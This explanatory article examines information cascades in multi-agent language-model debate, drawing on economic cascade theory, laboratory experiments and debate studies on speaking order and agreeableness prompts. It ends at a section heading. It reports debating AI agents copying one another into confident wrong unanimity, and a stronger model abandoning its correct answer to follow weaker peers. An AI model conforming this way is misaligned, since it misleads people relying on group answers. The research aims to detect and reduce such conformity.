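# Information cascades in multi-agent debate, and whether output uncertainty can detect them

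## Who sees which answers in a multi-agent debate

Multi-agent debate is a technique for getting better answers out of language models. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote at the end decides what the group as a whole replies. Researchers have tried it on arithmetic, on exam questions and on the grading of chatbot replies. (The name also belongs to an older proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. That is a different design with different problems.)

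Agents in a debate are meant to catch one another's mistakes, but they may also copy one another. Economists have studied such copying among people since *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described the information cascade, in which someone who has seen earlier choices follows them regardless of their own information. A cascade among debating agents would leave them in agreement, and most measures of a system's uncertainty are lower when agents agree. Whether anyone could detect the copying depends first on which answers each agent had read when it gave its own.

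### Agents, rounds and votes

An agent in these experiments is a language model together with the text in its prompt. It has no other memory, so it sees another agent's answer only if the debate software pastes that answer into its prompt. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), whose design much later work follows, the agents are copies of one model with identical instructions. The copies can still disagree because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) therefore treats an agent as a random function that takes a question and returns an answer. Other designs make the agents differ on purpose. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets the randomness to zero and gives each agent its own role, such as critic or psychologist.

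A round is one pass in which every agent answers once. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), an agent revising its answer sees the question, its own previous answer, and the previous answers and reasoning of all the other agents, which it is told to use "as additional advice". Debates usually run for two to five rounds. Papers number rounds differently, and some call the opening answers round 0 because no agent has seen another's answer yet.

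After the last round, the software counts the answers, and the most frequent one becomes the group's answer. Ties need a rule. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) breaks them by the alphabetical order of the option letters, and in the part of its data with open transcripts this rule decided 321 of 3,240 majorities, nearly a tenth. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) counts a debate without a majority as wrong, though only about one in a thousand of its debates ended that way.

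Taking a vote on the opening answers takes less compute than a debate and provides a baseline for measuring what the discussion adds. With three copies of ChatGPT, Du and colleagues got 69% of arithmetic problems right by voting alone and 82% after two rounds of debate. Choi and colleagues, with five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 77% over seven benchmarks by voting and 74% after two rounds in which all the agents read each other's answers. Such comparisons only make sense if the opening answers are independent, which is not true of every debate.

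### Simultaneous and sequential debate

In simultaneous debate, the design of Du and colleagues, all agents first answer without seeing any other agent's answer. Then they all revise at once, each with the previous round's answers in its prompt. In sequential debate, the agents speak one at a time in a fixed order, and each reads every earlier turn, including those in the current round. Chan and colleagues call the sequential version "one-by-one" and made it their default. They added a simultaneous version to "nullify the impact of the speaking order". With three agents and two rounds, the agents read the following answers.

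| Turn | Simultaneous: the agent has read | Sequential: the agent has read |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, agent 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Round 1, agent 2 | nothing | agent 1's answer |
| Round 1, agent 3 | nothing | the answers of agents 1 and 2 |
| Round 2, agent 1 | all round 1 answers | all round 1 answers |
| Round 2, agent 2 | all round 1 answers | all round 1 answers, and agent 1's new one |
| Round 2, agent 3 | all round 1 answers | all round 1 answers, and the new ones of agents 1 and 2 |
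| Independent answers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Longer debates add turns but no independent answers. In the debates of Xu and colleagues, three agents answer over four rounds, and only the first of the twelve turns is independent.

Chan and colleagues' pseudo-code and sample transcript for ChatEval are inconsistent about what the first speaker has read by round 2. The pseudo-code adds each reply only to the histories of agents later in the order, so the first speaker would never read anyone else's replies. In the transcript, however, the first speaker, Alice, begins its second turn by responding to the points of both other agents. The transcript is probably more accurate, because Xu and colleagues, who take their protocol from ChatEval, state that every turn draws on all the messages before it.

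It is not clear that sequential debate is worse than simultaneous debate. Chan and colleagues had three ChatGPT agents compare pairs of chatbot replies to 80 open-ended questions. The group's verdict matched the human verdict 60% of the time when the agents spoke one by one and 55% when they spoke simultaneously, but this is weak evidence because the difference is only four questions. Xu and colleagues, who studied far more debates, find that the first speaker disproportionately influences the result.

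The order in which agents answer can change what the transcript records. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and that on their own, agent 1 would answer D and agents 2 and 3 would answer B. Economists call these private signals, meaning what each agent would conclude before seeing anyone else's answer. A simultaneous debate records all three before the agents can influence each other, so the first round is D, B, B, and the majority is correct. In a sequential debate, agent 2 reads agent 1's answer and the argument for it before responding. If agent 2 goes along with agent 1, and agent 3 goes along with both, the first round is D, D, D, and the transcript doesn't show that two of the three agents would have been right on their own.

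"Independent" here means only that no agent had read another's output. Copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their errors, so three independent answers can easily be wrong together. A single recorded answer, given alone, is one sample of a model's private signal. For example, if a model asked alone answers B seven times in ten, its private signal is a leaning towards B.

### Entropy, semantic entropy and AUROC

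The standard measure of how far a set of answers spreads is entropy. Write p for the share of the answers that goes to each option; then the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. For five agents who split 3–2,

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits.

When all five agents agree, the only share is 1, and the entropy is 0 because log₂ 1 = 0. *The Value of Variance* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of candidate answers, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. With four candidates, the 3–2 split then scores 0.49. Entropy is coarse with only three agents because it can take just three values: 0 bits when all agree, 0.918 bits for a 2–1 split and 1.585 bits when all three differ.

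The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. Five agents on the right option and five on the same wrong one both score 0.

Entropy can also be computed over more than one set of answers from a debate. Within-run entropy measures the spread of answers among the agents in a single debate. Between-run entropy measures the spread of final answers when someone repeats the whole debate several times from the start. Within-run entropy can be zero even when between-run entropy is not. If five runs all end in unanimity, three on B and two on D, within-run entropy is 0 each time and between-run entropy is 0.971 bits.

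Entropy is harder to measure for free-form answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to handle this. The method samples several answers from a model, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes entropy over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a smaller language model checks. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but only 0.33 over the two meanings. (These figures use natural logarithms, which would give 0.67 for the 3–2 split above.) In debates over multiple-choice questions, the option letters already group the answers, so semantic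 entropy is the same as ordinary entropy.

A score like this is useful only if wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. The usual test is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 79% for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, against 69% for entropy over exact wordings. These results are for single models, not debates, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

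An uncertainty score based on how split the vote is can have a respectable AUROC even though it can't detect unanimous errors. Suppose two debates end in wrong answers, one by a 3–2 vote and one unanimously, and two end in right answers, both unanimously. There are four ways to pair a wrong debate with a right one. The split debate scores higher than both right ones, and the unanimous wrong debate ties with both, so the AUROC is (2 + 2 × ½) / 4 = 75%. But no threshold on the score can separate the unanimous wrong debate from the right ones.

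### Three things called collapse

Papers on debate use the word "collapse" for quite different events, which affects how many collapses they find. Tang and colleagues in practice count any wrong final decision as a collapse, since they compare debates that ended wrong with debates that ended right, regardless of how each began. Li and colleagues count only debates that start with a correct majority and end with a wrong one. One of Li and colleagues' panels, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 answering 200 questions, illustrates how much the two counts can differ.

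| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial majority right | 146 (preserved) | 6 (collapse) |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 (correction) | 43 (unrepaired) |

Of these debates, 49 collapsed in the broad sense and 6 in the narrow sense. The other 43 had a wrong majority before any agent had read another's answer, so copying cannot have caused the original error, though it may have helped it persist. Five corrections nearly offset the 6 narrow collapses, so accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%. Over 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many disciplines, Li and colleagues count 253 collapses. Always keeping the initial majority would have prevented 251 of them but lost 804 corrections.

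In wrong unanimity, all agents end on the same incorrect answer. Du and colleagues observed in 2023 that their debates typically converged on a single answer, which the models confidently affirmed even when it was wrong. Wrong unanimity can occur together with collapse, but each can also occur alone. A 2–1 vote for a wrong option may be a collapse, even in the narrow sense, but it is not unanimous. Three agents who start wrong and stay wrong are unanimous, but they never had a correct majority to lose. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) uses "collapse" in yet another sense, to mean the disappearance of disagreement, whether the agents end up right or wrong. In its panels of model judges, a single round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%.

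The unqualified term "collapse" is best reserved for Li and colleagues' sense, because it is the only one that requires something to have gone wrong during the debate itself. But their count starts from a majority of independent answers, and a sequential debate has only one independent answer. In the example above, the first round of the sequential debate was D, D, D. Someone who treated that as the initial majority would classify the debate as unrepaired, meaning wrong from the start, even though two of the three agents would have answered correctly alone.

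In a sequential debate, agent 2 reads agent 1's answer before giving its own, so measuring collapse requires answers from outside the debate. Xu and colleagues put every question to each model separately and use these standalone answers as the reference for whose view prevailed. They also run everything with randomness set to zero, which makes a standalone answer a better proxy for the private signal. It is still only a proxy, because it comes from a separate run and not from agent 2 inside the debate before it reads agent 1's answer.

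Someone relying on a debate in practice may well have no such reference answers, and will not have the correct one, since otherwise they would not need the debate. They have only the transcript, which ends with three D's. The final answers would be the same, with an entropy of zero, whether all three agents worked out D themselves or one worked it out and the other two followed. This leaves open whether copying can be recognised from the answers alone.

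## How an information cascade forms

An agent can have good reason to give up its own answer for someone else's. If two others have answered D, and only the agent's own working points to B, D may be the better bet. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that people who each make their best guess in this way may settle on a wrong answer by copying one another. In one of their illustrations, a journal referee learns that two other journals have rejected the paper, which is good reason to lean towards rejecting it too. If the referee does reject it, a fourth referee will count three rejections, although the third may be based only on the first two.

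### The first three agents

The simplest version of the model has two possible answers, here B and D, which are equally likely to be right. Agents answer one at a time. Each has a private signal that points to the right answer with probability p, which is greater than ½ and the same for everybody. The signals are independent, in the sense that one agent's misleading signal makes it no more likely that the next agent's signal misleads too. An agent sees every earlier answer but no earlier signal. All agents want only to be right, and all know that the others reason as they do. An agent that finds the two answers equally likely tosses a fair coin. (In the original, people decide whether to adopt or reject some practice, but the mathematics is the same.)

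A signal for B multiplies the odds on B by p/(1 − p), and a signal for D divides them by the same number. For p = 0.7, that number is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so one signal for B turns even odds into about 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70%.

Agent 1 has only its own signal, so its answer follows that signal. Every later agent can therefore work out agent 1's signal from its answer. Suppose agent 1 answers B.

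Agent 2 also answers B if its own signal is B. If its signal is D, the two signals cancel and the odds return to even, so agent 2 tosses the coin. Agent 2 therefore answers D only if its signal was D, but it may answer B after either signal.

If agent 2 has answered B, agent 3 has to allow for the coin. The chance of two B's is

- p × [p + ½(1 − p)] = p(1 + p)/2 = 0.595 if B is right, and
- (1 − p) × [(1 − p) + ½p] = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 = 0.195 if D is right.

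Together the two answers put the odds on B at 0.595/0.195, or 3.05 to 1. Suppose agent 3's own signal is D. That signal divides the odds by 2.33, leaving 1.31 to 1, a 56.7% probability that B is right, so agent 3 answers B. It would also answer B if its signal were B, so its answer doesn't depend on its signal. The same happens for every p in the allowed range, because the odds on B after a contrary signal are (1 + p)/(2 − p), which is greater than 1 whenever p is greater than ½.

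This makes agent 3 the first agent in an information cascade, and its turn is the cascade onset. Agent 4 knows that agent 3 would have answered B in any case, so it learns nothing from that answer. Agent 4 and every agent after it therefore face the same choice that agent 3 faced.

If agents 1 and 2 disagree, their signals must have been opposite, so the signals cancel out. Agent 3 is then in the same position as agent 1, and agent 4 in the same position as agent 2. This repeats for each pair until the two agents in a pair agree, and the next agent starts a cascade.

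### How often the cascade is wrong

With p = 0.7, the first two agents agree on the right answer 59.5% of the time and on the wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree and the process starts afresh. Write r for p(1 − p), the chance that a pair disagrees. After an even number n of agents, the probabilities are:

- cascade on the right answer: [p(1 + p)/2] × (1 − r^(n/2)) / (1 − r)
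- cascade on the wrong answer: [(1 − p)(2 − p)/2] × (1 − r^(n/2)) / (1 − r)
- no cascade yet: r^(n/2)

The fraction in the first two lines equals the sum 1 + r + r² + …, with one term for each pair that could have started a cascade so far. For p = 0.7, the formulas give these values.

| Agents so far | Right cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
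| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.04% |
| Long run | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

An agent answering alone would be right 70% of the time, and answering at the end of an endless sequence raises that by only 5.3 percentage points. Eleven agents who answered independently and took a majority vote would be wrong 7.8% of the time. Three independent voters would be wrong 21.6% of the time, which is still below the cascade's 24.7%. The gap between three independent agents and three in sequence is much wider for unanimous errors. Independent agents all give the wrong answer in 2.7% of cases (0.3³), whereas agents in sequence do so in 19.5%, because the third always copies the first two when they agree.

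Better signals make wrong cascades less common but do not eliminate them. Their share of all cascades falls from 36.8% at p = 0.6 to 6.0% at p = 0.9. Agents start copying early even when signals are weak. With p barely above ½, a cascade starts after the first two answers about 75% of the time, and the chance that none has started after ten is below 0.1%.

The exact figures depend on what indifferent agents do. If they toss a coin, then at p = 0.7 about 27% of cascades start from a pair whose signals disagreed but whose answers matched because of the toss. In the later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, indifferent agents follow their own signal instead. Two matching answers then always mean two matching signals, and the long-run share of right cascades is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 84.5%. This seemingly minor change improves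 accuracy a lot, but the remaining error of 15.5% is still twice that of eleven independent voters.

Under either rule, the order of the signals matters as much as their content. Four agents with the signals B, B, D, D, in that order, all answer B, but if the same signals arrive as D, D, B, B, they all answer D. Repeated runs on the same question can therefore settle on different answers, much as separate groups of listeners in the Music Lab experiment made different songs popular.

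### Why a long cascade is no stronger than a short one

Public belief is the probability that an observer who sees only the answers should assign to each option. In a run of B's with p = 0.7, the public belief in B starts at 50%, rises to 70% after agent 1 and 75.3% after agent 2, and then stays there. Agent 3 answers B whether B or D is right, so by Bayes' rule its answer leaves the odds unchanged, as does every later B in the run.

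An observer who overlooked the copying would treat ten B's as independent and put the odds for B at 2.33 to the tenth power, about 4,800 to 1, or a probability of 99.98%. Ten B's in a cascade justify only the odds of 3.05 to 1 that the first two provided. If the cascade is wrong, about 70% of the agents who join it have private signals for the right answer, but their answers reveal none of those signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if the signals had been visible, a long enough run of contrary ones would have changed the group's answer.

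Because the odds never exceed 3.05:1, a small piece of new evidence can overturn a cascade of any length. Suppose that after a thousand B answers, everyone sees a new public signal that points to D and is only as reliable as one agent's private signal. The odds on B fall from 3.05:1 to 1.31:1. If the next agent's private signal is D, the odds fall to 0.56:1 and it answers D; if its signal is B, it answers B. Its answer depends on its own signal again, so the cascade is over, and two D answers in a row would now start a cascade on D. The group ends up switching to D 62% of the time if D is right and 11% of the time if B is right. At p = 0.7, any public signal that is right more than 56.7% of the time is enough to make the next agent use its own signal again.

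Occasional public signals can make a right cascade much more likely over a long sequence. For p = 0.75, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person is in a right cascade 81% of the time if no public signals arrive. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

This fragility separates cascades from other kinds of conformity. When people conform to avoid punishment or because they benefit from matching the majority, each new conformist makes the pattern harder to break. In a cascade, additional followers don't make it any harder to break. A group that holds its position against good new evidence is therefore probably agreeing at least partly for some reason other than a cascade of the kind modeled in 1992.

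### What prevents or weakens a cascade

The most direct remedy is to hide the early answers at first. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may do better if nobody sees the first n choices until all n people have made them. Simultaneous debate includes an independent round of this kind, but sequential debate does not. If the first eleven agents answer blind, each reveals its signal, and any later agent can be right at least 92.2% of the time by following the majority. Later agents may still ignore their own signals, but the answer they copy is based on far more information. The blind agents do worse because they can't learn from each other, and are right only 70% of the time. That matters to people choosing a medical treatment, but hardly matters in a debate where only the group's answer counts. The gain is smaller for copies of one model, because their errors are not independent.

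The order of speakers also matters when some are better informed than others. Suppose agent 1's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Agent 2 should defer to agent 1 even when its own signal disagrees, and so should every later agent. The group is then right 71% of the time, less than the 75.3% it would have reached if agent 1's signal were also right 70% of the time. An expert helps the group more by speaking late. At p = 0.7, an agent whose signal is right more than 75.3% of the time will break a cascade that its signal contradicts, and later agents can learn from that. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and some courts still do something similar.

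Giving agents a finer set of possible answers can prevent cascades. In the binary model, agent 3 answers B whether it is 57% or 88% sure, so its answer doesn't reveal its signal. If agents instead reported their exact probabilities and were rewarded for being close to the truth, each report would depend on the agent's signal. Later agents could recover every signal from the reports, and public belief would keep improving. A cascade can still start with a continuous range of options if the range is capped. In the review's example, agents can report any probability up to 75%, so everyone who is more sure than that gives the same report. Adding options doesn't always help either, because agents may settle too early on an attractive compromise.

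Abhijit Banerjee's model of herd behaviour, published independently in the same year as that of Bikhchandani and colleagues, produces wrong cascades with a continuous range of choices. Only one point between 0 and 1 is right, and a near miss is worth no more than a wild guess. Some people have no signal, and the others have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, but they don't know which. If an earlier person has chosen a point, it has a real chance of being right, and moving slightly away from it would gain nothing. People therefore copy the point exactly instead of adjusting it slightly towards their own signal. Multiple-choice questions have the same all-or-nothing reward, since an answer is either right or wrong.

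These results assume that people see what others choose but not why. Debating agents usually post their reasoning along with their answers, which could in principle work like a finer set of choices. An agent that reads "B, though I could not rule out D" learns more than one that reads "B". Bikhchandani and colleagues accept that if early members of a group could explain the alternatives credibly and at no cost, the group should converge on the correct choice. How far the model applies to a debate therefore depends on whether the agents' stated reasons reliably show what they would have concluded alone.

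Cascades also disappear if private signals can be strong enough. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) replaces the two-valued signal with a general one. Whether cascades disappear then depends on how confident a signal alone could make an agent. Signals are bounded if that confidence always stays at least some fixed distance short of certainty, and unbounded if it can come arbitrarily close to certainty in either direction, however rarely. Two examples from the review show the difference. In both, the signal s is a number between 0 and 1.

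| | Density of s if B is right | Density of s if D is right | Private belief in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | ½ + s | 3/2 − s | between 25% and 75% |
| Unbounded | 2s | 2 − 2s | anywhere between 0% and 100% |

With two possible answers, the group eventually learns the right one if and only if signals are unbounded. Suppose public belief in B settled permanently at 90%. With unbounded signals, some agents would still have strong enough evidence for D to outweigh that belief, and there would be more such agents if D were right. Each new answer would therefore give some information about which option is right. As answers accumulated without end, they would eventually move public belief to certainty in the right answer, so it couldn't have settled at 90%. This argument fails with bounded signals because once public belief is strong enough, no private signal can change an agent's answer.

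A third outcome, between learning and a true cascade, is herding without a cascade. When signals are bounded but vary continuously, public belief may approach the level at which signals stop mattering without ever reaching it. From some point on, every agent gives the same answer, possibly the wrong one, although a strong enough signal would have led any of them to answer differently. Smith and Sørensen had already stressed in a 1996 draft that herds must arise in their setting but cascades need not.

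The condition on signals is hard to use in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that no data could distinguish very rare, very strong signals from signals that never get that strong, and that learning can be so slow that it looks like no learning. A debate of twelve turns may well end before any agent finds a proof of its answer. The equivalence is also specific to questions with two possible answers. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* argues that with more than two, whether a group learns depends on what its members want as well as on their information.

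### Cascades among people in the laboratory

The standard experiment comes from Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). The experimenters pick one of two urns at random. Each of six people privately sees one ball, then publicly guesses which urn it is. The ball's colour indicates the correct urn two times in three. The experimenters know which ball each person saw, so they can check whether someone who followed the others went against their own ball.

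People in this experiment did form cascades, though less reliably than the theory implies. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that 64% of Anderson and Holt's 45 sequences contained a cascade that lasted to the end, and that in 27% a cascade started and then broke. People went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it, compared with about 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it. Hung and Plott replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001), and in sequences of ten people cascades lasted to the end 62% of the time. They also observed substantial cascades in a version that rewarded people for agreeing with the others, which gave people another obvious reason to conform.

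Sequences of six or ten people are too short to show whether cascades last. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people, with signals that were right either five times in nine or six times in nine, and paid $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. A cascade started in every sequence, but only 17 of the 206 shorter sequences and 8 of the 116 longer ones had a cascade that never broke. Typically a cascade broke after a few turns and another formed, and the average sequence contained between three and eight cascades, depending on the treatment. The people who broke a cascade had a contrary signal 84% of the time. Most new cascades returned to the same urn, but after a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in more than 21% of cases, whereas fewer than 6% of right cascades gave way to a wrong one.

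Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make errors, and make them more often when an error lowers their expected payoff only slightly. Going against a cascade lowers the expected payoff less for someone whose signal contradicts it, so later people can take a deviation as evidence of a contrary signal. Every answer, including one that conforms, then carries a little information. Public belief therefore keeps changing, and in an infinitely long sequence it converges on the truth. This model may suit language models better than the original, since their answers are usually partly random too. A cascade is then a matter of degree, in which answers still depend on private signals, but only very weakly.

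Several later studies test whether people give their own signals too much weight. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and compared each choice with what had paid off in that situation. On average, people contradicted their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified doing so. When following others was the better choice, they did so less than half the time.

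Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a smaller bias than Weizsäcker did in a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the draws that happened to occur, although the participants had been told the true figures. Those estimates could be far off in situations that arose only a few times. Using the true figures, the 2012 paper found that people started following others once others were about 61% likely to be right, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. People made the better choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and 92% of the time when they should have followed their own signal. The correction is convincing because simulated players with accurate expectations also looked biased under Weizsäcker's method. The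 pooled data still show some overweighting of people's own signals, although the same three researchers found almost none in a single experiment of nearly 20,000 decisions.

In the worked example, agent 3, with a contrary signal, gave B a probability of only 56.7%, which would not have been enough to make the average person copy. That calculation had indifferent agents toss a coin, but in the data of Goeree and colleagues, 85% of indifferent people followed their own signal. This makes two matching answers better evidence and raises agent 3's probability to 64.8%. That is above the threshold of Ziegelmeyer and colleagues but below Weizsäcker's, so a real third person would be close to copying, and many would wait for more answers. Those who follow their own signal instead of copying are less likely to be right, but they help the people after them because their answers reveal more of the private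 signals.

People can also give their own signals too little weight. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), some participants watched a series of public guesses and then made a guess that nobody else would see. The public guesses came from people whose signals were right 67% of the time, while the observers' own signals were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. Observers with the weakest signals relied on them too much. Those with the strongest signals should always have followed them, because the public guesses never contained more information than about two 67% signals. Yet when contrary guesses outnumbered supporting ones by four or more, the average observer went along with the crowd, and observers with strong signals would have earned more had they seen no guesses. A well-informed latecomer corrects a wrong cascade in the 1992 model, but in this experiment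 the latecomer often joined it, apparently counting each repeated guess as fresh evidence.

All of these studies rely on knowing the private signals. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Kariv (2004) elicited people's beliefs as well as their choices, because identical choices can come from people who would have chosen differently had their signals been stronger. Without such information, the theory rules out very little. Goeree and colleagues show that if indifferent people can copy others, any sequence of choices is consistent with rational play for some set of private signals.

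## The case that sequential debate produces cascades

Sequential debate meets most of the conditions of the 1992 model, most importantly that later agents read earlier answers before giving their own. If this produces cascades, early answers should carry more weight than their reliability justifies, and the same agents should reach different results when they speak in a different order. An early error should also persist, even when most of the group would have avoided it alone. Jain and Krishnamurthy proved that language-model agents eventually herd if they use Bayes' rule to learn from one another's choices.

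Cascades may be even worse in debate than in the model, because agents in the model know when others are copying and debating agents are not told. The prompt that Xu and colleagues use introduces earlier answers as "the solutions to the problem from other agents", without mentioning that one solution may derive from another.

### Speaking first and speaking last

Xu and colleagues kept the agents and questions the same and changed only the speaking order. Each debate had two copies of a weaker model and one copy of a stronger one. Five weaker models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and Ministral 14B) and two stronger ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) made ten pairings. Every pairing debated 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines)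 and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems). The stronger model spoke either first or last in each of the four rounds.

Xu and colleagues measured influence using the questions where the two models' standalone answers differed and the debate ended with one of those answers. These made up about 45% of all questions.

| | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Debate, strong agent last | Debate, strong agent first |
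|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.29% | 62.32% | 66.43% | 68.78% |
| Disagreements won by the strong agent | – | – | 58.83% | 79.84% |

Speaking first increased an agent's influence by 21 percentage points. The strong agent won more disagreements when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 combinations and lower in eight.

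The first speaker's advantage probably doesn't come from where its answer appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qian Zhang and colleagues shuffled viewpoints that agents had written independently and found that those placed later in the prompt had more influence. If the same held in sequential debate, position alone would put the first speaker at a disadvantage. Its advantage more likely comes from shaping what the others write, as the cascade account requires.

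The effect was smallest on algebra, where the strong agent lost 8 points of influence by speaking last, and largest on SuperGPQA, where it lost 36. Agents can check each other's algebra step by step, which they can't do with specialist facts. The effect also shrank as the strong model's lead grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is only slightly better than Flash-Lite, won 80% of their SuperGPQA disagreements when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last. Gemini 3 Flash, which is far better than GPT-4o mini, won 91% of their algebra disagreements when it spoke first and 88% when it spoke last. This fits the 1992 model, in which a well-informed latecomer can break a cascade.

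In one debate on SuperGPQA, Flash gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly alone. The question was what determines the profile dimensions of a key, the machine part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft, while Flash-Lite chose the thickness of the key. In the debate, two copies of Flash-Lite spoke first and chose thickness. Flash then chose thickness too, with a justification much like theirs and no mention of the shaft's diameter. All three kept that answer to the end. Xu and colleagues picked this debate as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

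Whether the strong agent should give way depends on whether the two weak answers count as one piece of evidence or two. This calculation uses the average accuracies, 62.3% for the strong agent and 41.3% for the weak ones, and assumes a ten-option question on which wrong answers spread evenly over the nine incorrect options. If the weak agents were independent, their two matching answers would outweigh one contrary strong answer by about 2.7 to 1. But they are copies of one model with randomness set to zero and would almost always give the same answer alone, so their two answers are worth little more than one. Counting them as one gives odds of about 2.35 to 1 in favour of the strong agent. A strong agent that reasoned well but did not know that the other two were copies could therefore discard the better answer.

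The results are still far from pure copying. The strong agent won most disagreements even when it spoke last, and the group was more accurate than the strong model alone in both orders. If every later agent had copied the first speaker, the strong agent would have won every disagreement when it spoke first and none when it spoke last. The group would have been only as accurate as its first speaker, at 62.3% with the strong agent first and 41.3% with it last.

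The agents also seem to have deferred selectively. If deference had been unrelated to who was right, the 21-point loss of influence should have lowered accuracy by roughly 4.4 points (21% of the 21-point accuracy gap between the models), but accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. In a pilot on 50 GPQA questions, the majority became more accurate between the first and fourth rounds, so the opening answers did not determine the outcome of every debate.

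Xu and colleagues take the gain over the strong model alone as a sign that the weak agents contribute useful information. They may be right, but a debate also gives the strong agent four turns instead of one, which could produce some of the gain by itself. The experiment also does not separate the effect of speaking late from the effect of facing a majority. A strong agent that speaks last reads two answers before its first turn, and they did not test it in the middle, where it would read only one.

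### Making the strong agent less agreeable

If the strong agent loses influence because it gives in too easily, a more stubborn one should do better. Xu and colleagues tested this in the debates where the strong agent spoke last, using prompts based on agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. The low-agreeableness prompt tells an agent to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". The high-agreeableness prompt tells it to accommodate others' reasoning and favour compromise.

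| Prompted agents | Disagreements won by the strong agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent, low agreeableness | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong agent, high agreeableness | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Weak agents, low agreeableness | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Weak agents, high agreeableness | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent low, weak agents high | 71.4% | 67.2% |

Prompting the strong agent to be stubborn restored almost half of the influence it lost when it spoke last, and about 70% of the lost accuracy. With an agreeable strong agent, the group did slightly worse than the strong model alone. The prompts barely changed how accurate the models were on their own, so the effect comes from how the agents treat each other's answers. Prompts about extraversion mainly changed the length of the agents' justifications and affected influence in no clear pattern.

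Making the weak agents agreeable as well increased the strong agent's influence further but lowered accuracy, perhaps because the weak agents then gave up some correct answers.

Stubbornness worked here partly because the experimenters knew which agent was stronger. A stubborn agent that is wrong will also resist correction. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers unanimously give a wrong one, and how often it accepts their correct answer after making a mistake. Most remedies for conformity improved one rate but worsened the other. On exam questions whose answers a model can derive, only reasoning before answering improved both.

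### Language models in the Music Lab

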